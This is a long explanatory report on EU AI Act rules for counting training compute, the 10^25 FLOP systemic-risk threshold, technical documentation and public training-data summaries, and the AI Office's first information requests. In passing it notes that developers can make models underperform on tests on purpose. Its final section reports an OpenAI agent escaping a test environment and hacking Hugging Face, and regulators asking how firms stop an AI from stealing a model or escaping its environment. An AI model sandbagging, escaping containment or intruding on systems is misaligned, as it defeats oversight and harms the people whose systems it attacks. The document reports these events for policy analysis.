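A poor guess at utilisation can also use up the allowance. If the company assumed 40 per cent and the true figure lay anywhere in Epoch AI's range, the error would be at most 25 per cent of the estimate. Across the wider range that Erben and colleagues give, it could reach 50 per cent. After the run, a developer should be able to estimate utilisation more accurately, because it can measure how many tokens its chips processed per second.

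Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate and use their geometric mean. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each. Officials could also treat a large gap as a sign of a possible mistake. The Commission asks for only one method, which saves work but removes this check.

The standard is the provider's own judgement, so an official who doubts the figure will mostly have to examine how the provider reached it. The Commission expects providers to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties. In the example run, the company should be able to show where the 40 per cent came from, how many synthetic tokens it discarded, and why it counted the reinforcement-learning attempts.

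### Points the Commission left open

The Commission does not mention those attempts, which engineers call rollouts. The company in the example counted all of them, including the half it did not train on. That is the better reading, because the attempts help to improve the model, they are private, and a discarded attempt is much like a discarded synthetic sample. A provider could reply that "synthetic data" means a stored dataset, not text that a model generates and uses within the training loop. Without the attempts, the example run comes to 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, still above the threshold.

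Erben and colleagues would count rollouts for a different reason. They say that rollouts depend on the model's current state and are of little use for training another model. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute.

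The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models and parent models but does not say whether a provider must count the compute used to run them. Running a reward model with 100 billion parameters on all 6 trillion tokens in the example run would add 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Distillation could add much more. A dense parent model with a trillion parameters that processed all 13 trillion pre-training tokens would perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the example run's total. Erben and colleagues would count the parent's forward passes. They would probably count under the Commission's general rule too, since the parent's output plainly contributes to the new model's capabilities, but a provider could still reasonably argue for leaving them out.

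The Commission adds that the exclusion applies even if the parent "coincides with the concerned model". Taken literally, this would let a company distil a model into itself and leave the earlier training out of the model's total. That reading is very unlikely to be right, because the Commission also wants providers to include any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* raises the related question of whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its synthetic data. In the EU, it probably should not. The Commission mentions only the forward passes that generate the data, and it leaves out the training of parent models in the similar case of distillation.

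#### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The Commission offers the 6 · P · D formula, where P is the total number of parameters, only for some dense models and gives no version for mixtures of experts. A provider can instead use the general method and count the operations the model performs, which means using only the active parameters. Erben and colleagues and Epoch AI both do this.

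Counting all of a model's parameters, rather than only the active ones, can put it above the threshold. The K2 Team's largest model is well below the threshold, at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, when only its active parameters are counted. Mistakenly counting all 375 billion parameters would give 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

#### Low-precision arithmetic

Chips can calculate faster with less precise numbers. Halving the length of a number from 16 bits to 8 typically doubles the peak speed. The Commission counts every operation the same, whatever its precision. *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, does too. A company that switches to 8-bit numbers can therefore finish sooner and spend less without changing its count.

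In the hardware formula, the peak speed and the utilisation must both refer to the number format that the company used. Suppose the example run had used 8-bit numbers at 40 per cent of the higher 8-bit peak speed. If the company left the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the formula, it would report only half its compute. A run that uses several formats needs a separate calculation for each phase. If different jobs share the same chips and the company cannot separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the shortest format, which may overstate the total.

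How to count compute is less clear for models that replace most multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit values. The Commission refers only to floating-point precision, whereas the Frontier Model Forum also counts integer operations. For BitNet, a design of this kind, Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16. That would reduce the example run's pre-training compute from 7.8 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. But they derived 0.16 from the energy the operations consume, which is hard to reconcile with counting all operations equally.

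#### Several models from one pre-training run

Suppose the company had trained two versions of its pre-trained model, one for programmers and one for doctors. The pre-trained model took 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, including the synthetic data, and each version used another 1.0 × 10^24. The total for each version would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

The Commission would treat both versions as one model, so an official could add the two branches and get 1.08 × 10^25. The company could answer that neither version gained anything from the other's training and the general rule covers only compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The company's argument seems stronger, but the Commission has not addressed the case.

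If the company later merged the two versions, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25, because the Commission includes the compute behind all the weights that go into a merger. The shared pre-training should count only once, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about how to count compute when a company builds a mixture of experts out of separate existing models. If ten models each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission's rule on inherited weights leads to a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten figures, 10^25, because combining models does not necessarily create new capabilities. They acknowledge that a company could use their approach to hide compute.

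### How other methods would count the example run

Published compute figures are often hard to compare because the people who produce them count different work. The example run is above the threshold under some counting methods and below it under others.

| Method | Generating private synthetic data | Generating rollouts | Total for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Counted | Probably counted | 1.18 × 10^25, or 1.06 × 10^25 without rollouts |
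| Erben and colleagues | Left out if reusable | Counted | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI | Left out | Not specified | 9.6 × 10^24 or 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not specified | Not specified | Between 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.18 × 10^25 |

Erben and colleagues leave out reusable synthetic data because a company can store it and train other models on it, as it could with text written by people. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Leaving it out can lower the count substantially. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25 per cent as much compute as the model's pre-training, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. In the example run, the share is 13 per cent.

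In its analysis of compute policy, Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute together, but its database has a separate column for fine-tuning. The main column might therefore show only the pre-training figure for the example run, 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The methods also allow different shortcuts. The Frontier Model Forum permits approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent, such as ignoring some minor operations within the network. Erben and colleagues would let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the compute, unless the authority asks about them. In the example run, the rollouts make up 11 per cent of Erben and colleagues' total. If the company left these out as well, its count would be 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A 20 per cent allowance is too generous for a model this close to the threshold,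 though it is reasonable for one far from it.

The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that when several versions of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only the best version in each period, such as six months. This implies that compute is totaled separately for each version, which supports the company that trained one model for programmers and another for doctors.

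Outside estimates are much less precise than the Commission's 30 per cent. Epoch AI attaches a 90 per cent confidence interval to its database entries, and even in its most certain category that interval runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. For a pre-training figure of 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the range is 2.6 × 10^24 to 2.3 × 10^25. Such an estimate can't show which side of the threshold the example run is on. It would also be a poor guide for a company applying the one-third test to a modification.

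## Whether the 10^25 threshold catches the right models

The AI Act treats training compute above 10^25 FLOP as evidence that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. But compute is only loosely connected to ability, and governments and researchers disagree about whether 10^25 is still the right threshold.

### Why use compute at all

Compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because a company can estimate it before training and others can check it afterwards. Benchmarks, standard tests of what a model can do, measure ability more directly. However, Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can run them until the model exists, that scores depend on how the questions are worded, and that a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. They also considered a threshold based on spending, but it would need rules on whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

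There is good evidence that training compute tracks a model's overall ability. Across 231 language models, those with larger training runs predicted text more accurately, and compute also helps predict average scores across many tests. But it is unreliable for any single task, so an official can learn little from a FLOP count about a particular ability, such as helping with a cyberattack.

A compute threshold also spares small companies, because large runs are expensive. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million, while Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives tens of millions of dollars for a model of this scale. Whichever figure is right, the protection weakens as compute gets cheaper. Erben and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much compute each year, so a $7 million run would cost about $4 million two years later.

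### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that developers probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It believes another 22 are below the threshold but isn't certain. The list stops in mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for December 2026. Developers announced about two such models a month in 2024, and at that pace the count would be close to 70 by December 2026. The 33 models came from 12 developers, so a report that gives the number as 12 may be counting developers instead of models.

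Many of the entries are informed guesses. Epoch AI labels nine of them high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative. For some models it inferred the compute from benchmark scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly putting it above the threshold. Six of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small change in the counting rules could change whether they belong on the list.

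Forecasts are even less certain. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their ranges ran from 25 to 2,007.

The largest runs now far exceed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the threshold. A company that now trains a model with as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, still has to notify the Commission, although the model may be far less advanced than the leading ones.

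### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, for example with cleaner data or a better architecture. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, another developer could have matched GPT-4 in 2025 with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and would not have had to notify anyone.

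A small amount of extra training can also improve a model a lot. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on good synthetic data raised its score on a school mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent more compute. Small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones, so this result is less alarming than it looks.

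In a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, Sara Hooker argued that small models beat large ones more and more often. Erben and colleagues accept that better algorithms will let smaller models catch up, but they argue that the threshold should identify the frontier, the handful of most advanced models at any time, and that developers have tended to use efficiency gains for still larger runs. The Commission can deal with dangerous smaller models individually.

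That answer works as long as the best models are also among the largest. Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5 complicates that assumption. GPT-5 was presumably still above 10^25 FLOP, so the present threshold would cover it, but a much higher one might not.

Much of the disagreement comes from two aims for the law. The threshold has to fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, but it has to rise with the size of training runs if the aim is to catch the leading models of the day. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. Yet *Article 51* lists algorithmic improvements among the developments that may require a new threshold, and they are usually a reason to lower it.

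### Distillation and longer answers

A company could train a parent model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, then use 3 × 10^24 to distil it into a much smaller model that imitates it. The small model would learn much of its ability from the parent, but its official total would leave out the parent's training and so fall below the threshold. Size alone can also put models from the same product family on different sides of the threshold. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 are above it and that their "mini" versions are probably below it.

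If the parent's training counted, even a tiny model that learned one narrow skill from the parent would inherit the full 2 × 10^26. When a model has several parents, it is also hard to decide how much of its ability came from each. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset for teaching models which answers people prefer. Its makers used 17 models, many of them with undisclosed compute.

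Leaving out the parent model does little harm if its developer already has to notify the Commission about it. The gap is more serious if a company outside the EU releases only the small model.

The count also excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions. A dense model with 30 billion parameters uses about 6 × 10^14 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. If it makes 100 attempts of that length and a program picks the best, it uses about 6 × 10^16 FLOP. The chosen answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same.

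Erben and colleagues consider this a matter for the businesses that use a model, and so outside a threshold aimed at developers. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the developer often trains the model to reason at length and sells it on that basis. The harder problem is practical, since a company planning a training run can't know how long its future customers will let the model reason.

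### How the Commission can designate smaller models

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. It can do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel must give reasons for an alert and describe the facts behind it. By November 2026 the panel had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

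Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other tests, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
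- the number of registered end-users

Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The annex has no other numerical cut-off and no rule for weighing the criteria against each other.

Suppose the small distilled model scores close to the best models on difficult tests and has 40,000 business users in the EU. The Commission could designate it for its ability and reach, even though its compute is less than a third of the threshold. The Commission could also account for long answers by testing the model with plenty of time to reason.

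Designation is much less useful for early warning, because the Commission or the panel first has to find the model, and most of the evidence appears only after release. If the company has published the weights, people may have downloaded thousands of copies by then. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designations.

The Commission can make the criteria more specific through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without the need for a new one. It may not do so soon. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note in which the Commission made the review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria.

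### Raising the threshold to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They want the AI Office to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they think the current threshold includes too many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They acknowledge that 10^25 may be reasonable if the aim is to cover more than the frontier.

The change would have excluded most of the 33 models Epoch AI identified. Epoch AI gives a compute figure for 25 of them, and only two of these, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. The excluded models would have included GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, and both models from the French company Mistral, the only EU developer on the list.

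Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also bring only short relief. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models, such as those that set records or have many users, will be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest.

| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
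|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario, a threshold of 10^26 would cover about as many models at the start of 2027 as 10^25 did in mid-2025. That number is higher than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want the AI Office to examine.

A threshold that follows the frontier therefore has to keep moving. One way is to set it at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, it would now be about 5 × 10^25, half the figure that Erben and colleagues recommend. But companies could influence such a threshold by choosing what to disclose, and the rules could change halfway through a developer's run. Scheduled reviews would be more predictable. With reviews every six months, the Commission would have to allow for compute roughly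 doubling before the next one.

The study's summary suggests two reviews a year, but its detailed discussion leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, on the grounds that breakthroughs can arrive suddenly. The study also suggests that regulators publish non-binding projections of future thresholds to help companies plan.

A higher threshold is easier to justify for the safety duties than for notification. A basic notice costs a company little, while risk assessments and security measures cost far more, and the AI Office has limited staff to examine them. The Act attaches all these duties to the same class of models, so the Commission can't raise the threshold for one without raising it for the others.

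### The Commission's review

France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported updating the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, so these experts presumably want a clearer or easier procedure.

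The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, which produced the Digital Omnibus. It can change the threshold by delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments.

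An undated European Commission page describes the threshold as "currently under review". It is unclear how far the review has progressed since April. According to Uuk, on 16 November 2026 the AI Office presented the Act's Advisory Forum with a survey of recent developments in AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Revising the threshold would require evidence of this kind, but the AI Office may have gathered it for other reasons.

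Even after the Commission adopts a new threshold, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, normally have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for early 2027 should therefore expect to notify, even if it thinks the threshold will soon rise.

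## What EU law requires providers to record about data and training

A provider can notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model with a compute figure and the method used to calculate it, but it must keep much more extensive records. Companies whose models fall far below 10^25 FLOP must keep records too. *Article 53* of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be public, and it has caused most of the disagreement.

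### The technical file

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation. The provider must record basic facts such as the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. It must also explain how it trained the model, which main design choices it made and why, and what it designed the model to optimise for.

The annex covers data in a single long sentence and sets no level of detail. The *Model Documentation Form*, a questionnaire in the Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, fills that gap. A company that completes the form records:

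- the type of data, such as text or images, and its provenance, chosen from six categories that include web crawling, user data and synthetic data
- how it obtained and selected the data, including how it labelled examples, which models generated synthetic data, and how it acquired the rights to data from third parties
- how it cleaned and transformed the data, for instance by removing advertisements
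- the number of data points used for training, testing and validation (comparing versions during development), with a definition of the unit
- the subjects, regions and languages that the data covers
- any methods it used to detect unsuitable sources, such as child sexual abuse material or personal data that it could not lawfully process
- any methods it used to deal with identifiable biases

Because the last two items use the word "any", a company that never checked for bias can complete the form by saying so, although it would then have to defend that answer to an official. The recommended lengths for the five descriptive entries about data total only 1,400 words, for a dataset that may contain trillions of tokens.

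Annex XI also covers compute, training time and energy. For the example run, the company would report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training lasted 28 days on 8,000 chips, which the company would round to 3 × 10^1 days and 2 × 10^5 chip-days on the form. At 700 watts each, the chips would have used about 3,800 megawatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. A company that rents its chips may lack the information for such an estimate, in which case it can enter "N/A" for energy but has to identify what is missing.

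The company chooses which period to measure and has to describe it. An official who overlooked that description might divide the compute of the whole example run by the chip time of pre-training alone, and conclude that the chips ran at about 70 per cent of their peak speed when the true figure was 40. An accurate record would then look suspicious, because Erben and colleagues' typical range ends at 60 per cent.

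For systemic-risk models, Annex XI adds three items:

- a detailed description of how the provider evaluated the model, with the results
- where applicable, its adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and its adaptations of the model, including alignment and fine-tuning
- where applicable, the system architecture, showing how the software components fit together

These additions mostly concern testing and safety. A provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP has to record much the same facts about its data as a provider of one trained with 5 × 10^23. The form has no fields for the additions, and signatories largely cover them in the Model Report they write under the Code's safety chapter.

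### Who sees which entries

The AI Office receives the information only if it asks, and a national authority has to request it through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the entries that the authority strictly needs at the time. Companies that build products on the model don't have to ask, because the provider should make the entries meant for them available from the start.

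The form sets a different level of precision for each recipient.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight bands | One of eight bands |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not given |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four bands, from under 1 month to over 6 | Not given |
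| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not given |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not given |
| Types of data source | Categories | Categories | Categories |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | About 300 words | About 300 words | Not given |
| How it cleaned data | About 300 words | About 300 words | About 300 words |
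| Checks for unsuitable sources | About 400 words | About 400 words | Not given |
| Checks for bias | About 200 words | About 200 words | Not given |

The required numbers of significant figures are minimums. At that precision, the AI Office would learn that the example run used 1.3 × 10^13 tokens for pre-training, and a national authority would see 1 × 10^13.

An order of magnitude is a poor guide near the threshold. The form doesn't specify whether a company should round 8 × 10^24 FLOP up to 10^25 or write 10^24, so a national official who reads "10^25" can't be sure that the model is above the threshold. The parameter bands have a similar flaw, since the example run's model has 100 billion parameters, exactly where one band ends and the next begins.

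Companies that modify models need the original training compute to apply the Commission's one-third test. As the last column shows, the form gives them neither that figure nor the number of tokens from which they could estimate it. Annex XII sets the Act's own minimum for these companies. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it covers the type and provenance of the data and how the provider curated it, but does not mention compute.

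### Ten years of records

Signatories of the Code must update the documentation when the facts change and keep the earlier versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. If a provider is outside the EU, Article 54 requires its authorised representative to keep a copy of the technical documentation for the same ten years.

Article 53 sets no retention period, so a European company that has not signed the Code has no express period to follow, though it would be rash to choose one shorter than the Code's. Each company can decide how to store the underlying facts.

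### The exemption for open-source models

Some open-source providers don't have to keep the technical file or prepare the information for companies building on the model. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

The copyright policy and the public summary remain compulsory for openly released models. Recital 104 of the Act explains that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

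The exemption excludes systemic-risk models because, according to Recital 104, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient grounds for excusing them from the Act's duties. The technical file helps officials supervise risk, and they can't learn from published weights how the developer tested the model or what it filtered out of the data. Recital 112 also notes that safety measures are harder to apply once people have copies of the model.

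As a result, the most open developers may have the fewest documentation duties. The K2 Team, whose published data and logs go far beyond what the form requires, could qualify for the exemption if its licence met the conditions and it offered its models in the EU. A company that released the example run's weights under the same licence would still have to keep the full file.

### The public training summary

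Providers must write the summary using the AI Office's template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers data from every stage of training, whether or not copyright protects it. It excludes documents that a model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

Suppose the example run's 13 trillion pre-training tokens consist of 7 trillion from public datasets, 4 trillion that the company crawled from 1.2 million internet domains, 1.5 trillion of synthetic text and 0.5 trillion from licensed data.

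| Part of the template | What the provider publishes | Entry for the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large dataset; a general description of the others | Common Crawl, snapshots from January to June 2026, with links; smaller sets of code and mathematics |
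| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and its type | Yes; text |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | None |
| Data the provider crawled | Name, purpose and behaviour of the crawler; dates; kinds of site; list of top domains | The company's own crawler, March 2025 to August 2026; news, forums and reference sites; a file of 120,000 domain names |
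| User data | Whether there is any, its type, and which services it came from | No |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market; a description of any others | The company's earlier model, with a link to its summary |
| Other sources | A description in prose | Problems and answers written by hired specialists |
| Copyright opt-outs | Measures to respect them | The crawler obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website sets rules for crawlers |
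| Illegal content | A general description of measures to remove it | Lists of blocked sites; automatic classifiers |

Images, audio and video have their own bands. The top band starts at 1 billion images, or 1 million hours of audio or video.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that the provider used. For the example run, the threshold is 210 billion tokens. A provider can't avoid it by splitting a dataset.

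#### Domains and licences

The domain list is the most useful part for a rights holder who wants to know whether a company took material from a particular website. The provider ranks the domains it scraped by how much content it took from each, and names the top 10 per cent. A small or medium-sized firm names the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. In the example run, which scraped 1.2 million domains, a large company would list 120,000 and a small one 1,000.

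Even the longer list would probably omit a novelist's personal website, because sites with a lot of content rank higher. The Commission recommends that a provider tell rights holders on request whether it used protected material from an unlisted domain, but answering is voluntary.

The list also covers only what the provider crawled or had crawled for it. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so the provider names and links to it without listing the domains inside. In the example run, this leaves out the domains behind much of the 7 trillion tokens of public data. A rights holder can search the archive directly, but first needs to know which snapshots the provider used.

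Providers have to disclose even less about licensed data, because the Commission reasons that the rights holders are parties to the agreements and already know about them. That reasoning doesn't cover an author whose publisher signed an agreement without telling them.

#### When the summary is due

A provider must publish the summary by the day it puts the model on the EU market, on its website and wherever it distributes the model. If further training on additional data changes the answers in the summary, the provider must update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that becomes the provider of a modified model describes only the data it added and names the original model.

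Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models from before August 2025. For these models, they may leave gaps if the information no longer exists or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but must explain each gap. Breaking the summary rules can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. The AI Office will not check whether a provider used any particular work.

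### What companies have published

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that in 2025 OpenAI and Google included only very brief descriptions of training data in the documents accompanying their new models, and Mistral added a section to its technical documentation.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored the five documents on up to 242 points, such as whether the provider had given a contact address. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 per cent.

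These scores measure how well a company filled in the template, not how much a reader learns from it. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, got 87 and 95 per cent partly because the template requires so little about licences. The researchers also chose how to weight each question. Still, the Swiss result is strong evidence that a company can complete the template properly.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey from the Dublin group where two of the three researchers work, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to lack one. The AI Office has sent formal requests to more than 30 companies without a detailed summary. Small developers still get the best grades, and one summary from the French company Pleias got an A+ on both measures. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral have no grade above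 C+.

The domain list is the clearest omission. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most of those that used Common Crawl had not identified the version.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is typical. Where the template requires domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". Common Crawl is the only public dataset it names. When asked whether it has licensed data from rights holders, OpenAI ticks "Other" instead of yes or no, although the template has no such option. OpenAI says its crawled data starts in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, so other collectors presumably gathered some of it.

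The same document does disclose that OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings, and generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) discloses that part of the training data came from "acquired physical texts", and that the company may use data from its employees' work with internal models. The entry for domain names describes kinds of site and mentions "top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net", but a website owner cannot tell from this whether their site was used. Anthropic also gives only the types of model that generated its synthetic data, although the template requires it to name any models that are on the market.

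The size bands no longer separate small models from large ones. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard compared 11 summaries and found that SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was in the top band for text, as was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Maynard also points out that no outsider checks the answers and no central register of summaries exists.

### The dispute over detail

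Critics began complaining about the template before most companies had used it. Open Future, a civil-society group that had proposed its own version, wanted exact figures for the size and composition of datasets. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects that "the level of detail has been watered down" in favour of broad ranges. According to the AI Accountability Lab, some companies don't name their crawlers, and rights holders can't block a crawler from their sites without knowing its name.

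Developers argue that their choice of data is a trade secret. xAI has made this argument in court against a California law that requires a summary of training data. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) recounts the company's claims that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* describes a wider industry fear that competitors could use detailed disclosures to reconstruct a developer's training strategy.

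That fear is reasonable for data proportions. If the company behind the example run published its split between public, crawled, licensed and synthetic text, competitors could copy a mixture that may have taken many experiments to find. The Commission accepted this point and left the exact mix out of the template.

The trade secrets argument is weaker for domain names. Because a list includes only sites whose content the company used, it would reveal which ones passed the company's filters, but not how much weight each one had in training. The Commission considered trade secrets when it wrote the template and still required the top 10 per cent of domain names, so a developer that publishes categories instead is disputing a decision the Commission has already made.

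Orr notes that copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason to disclose as little as possible. A list of domains would be useful to a claimant's lawyers even if it contained no trade secrets.

Orr also doubts that longer lists would achieve much, because they show what a company used but not why it chose that material or left other material out. Part of that explanation should already be on record, because the Model Documentation Form has space for about 200 words on the reasons for the main design choices in training and 300 on how the company selected its data. Only the AI Office and national authorities may ask to see these answers.

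## The AI Office's first information requests and its duty of confidentiality

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (a model that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three intrusions of its own. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had told the Commission before telling the public. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

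### The August requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the week of 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to that Monday. Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests had gone out "this week" in an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a spokesman confirmed the requests the same day. Virkkunen also posted about them on LinkedIn over the weekend of 29 August, which may explain Mondaq's date.

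One set of requests concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds a question about whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The AI Office enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

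The other set, on copyright and training data, went to companies that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv and Mondaq both put the number of recipients at more than 30. However, TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes Virkkunen as saying that about 20 companies received this set and about ten the one on safety. "More than 30" is therefore probably the total for both.

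The Commission has not published a list of recipients, but Virkkunen has confirmed that they include OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. She also said that some providers received no request because the AI Office was already in close contact with them, so the lack of a request is little evidence of whether a company complies.

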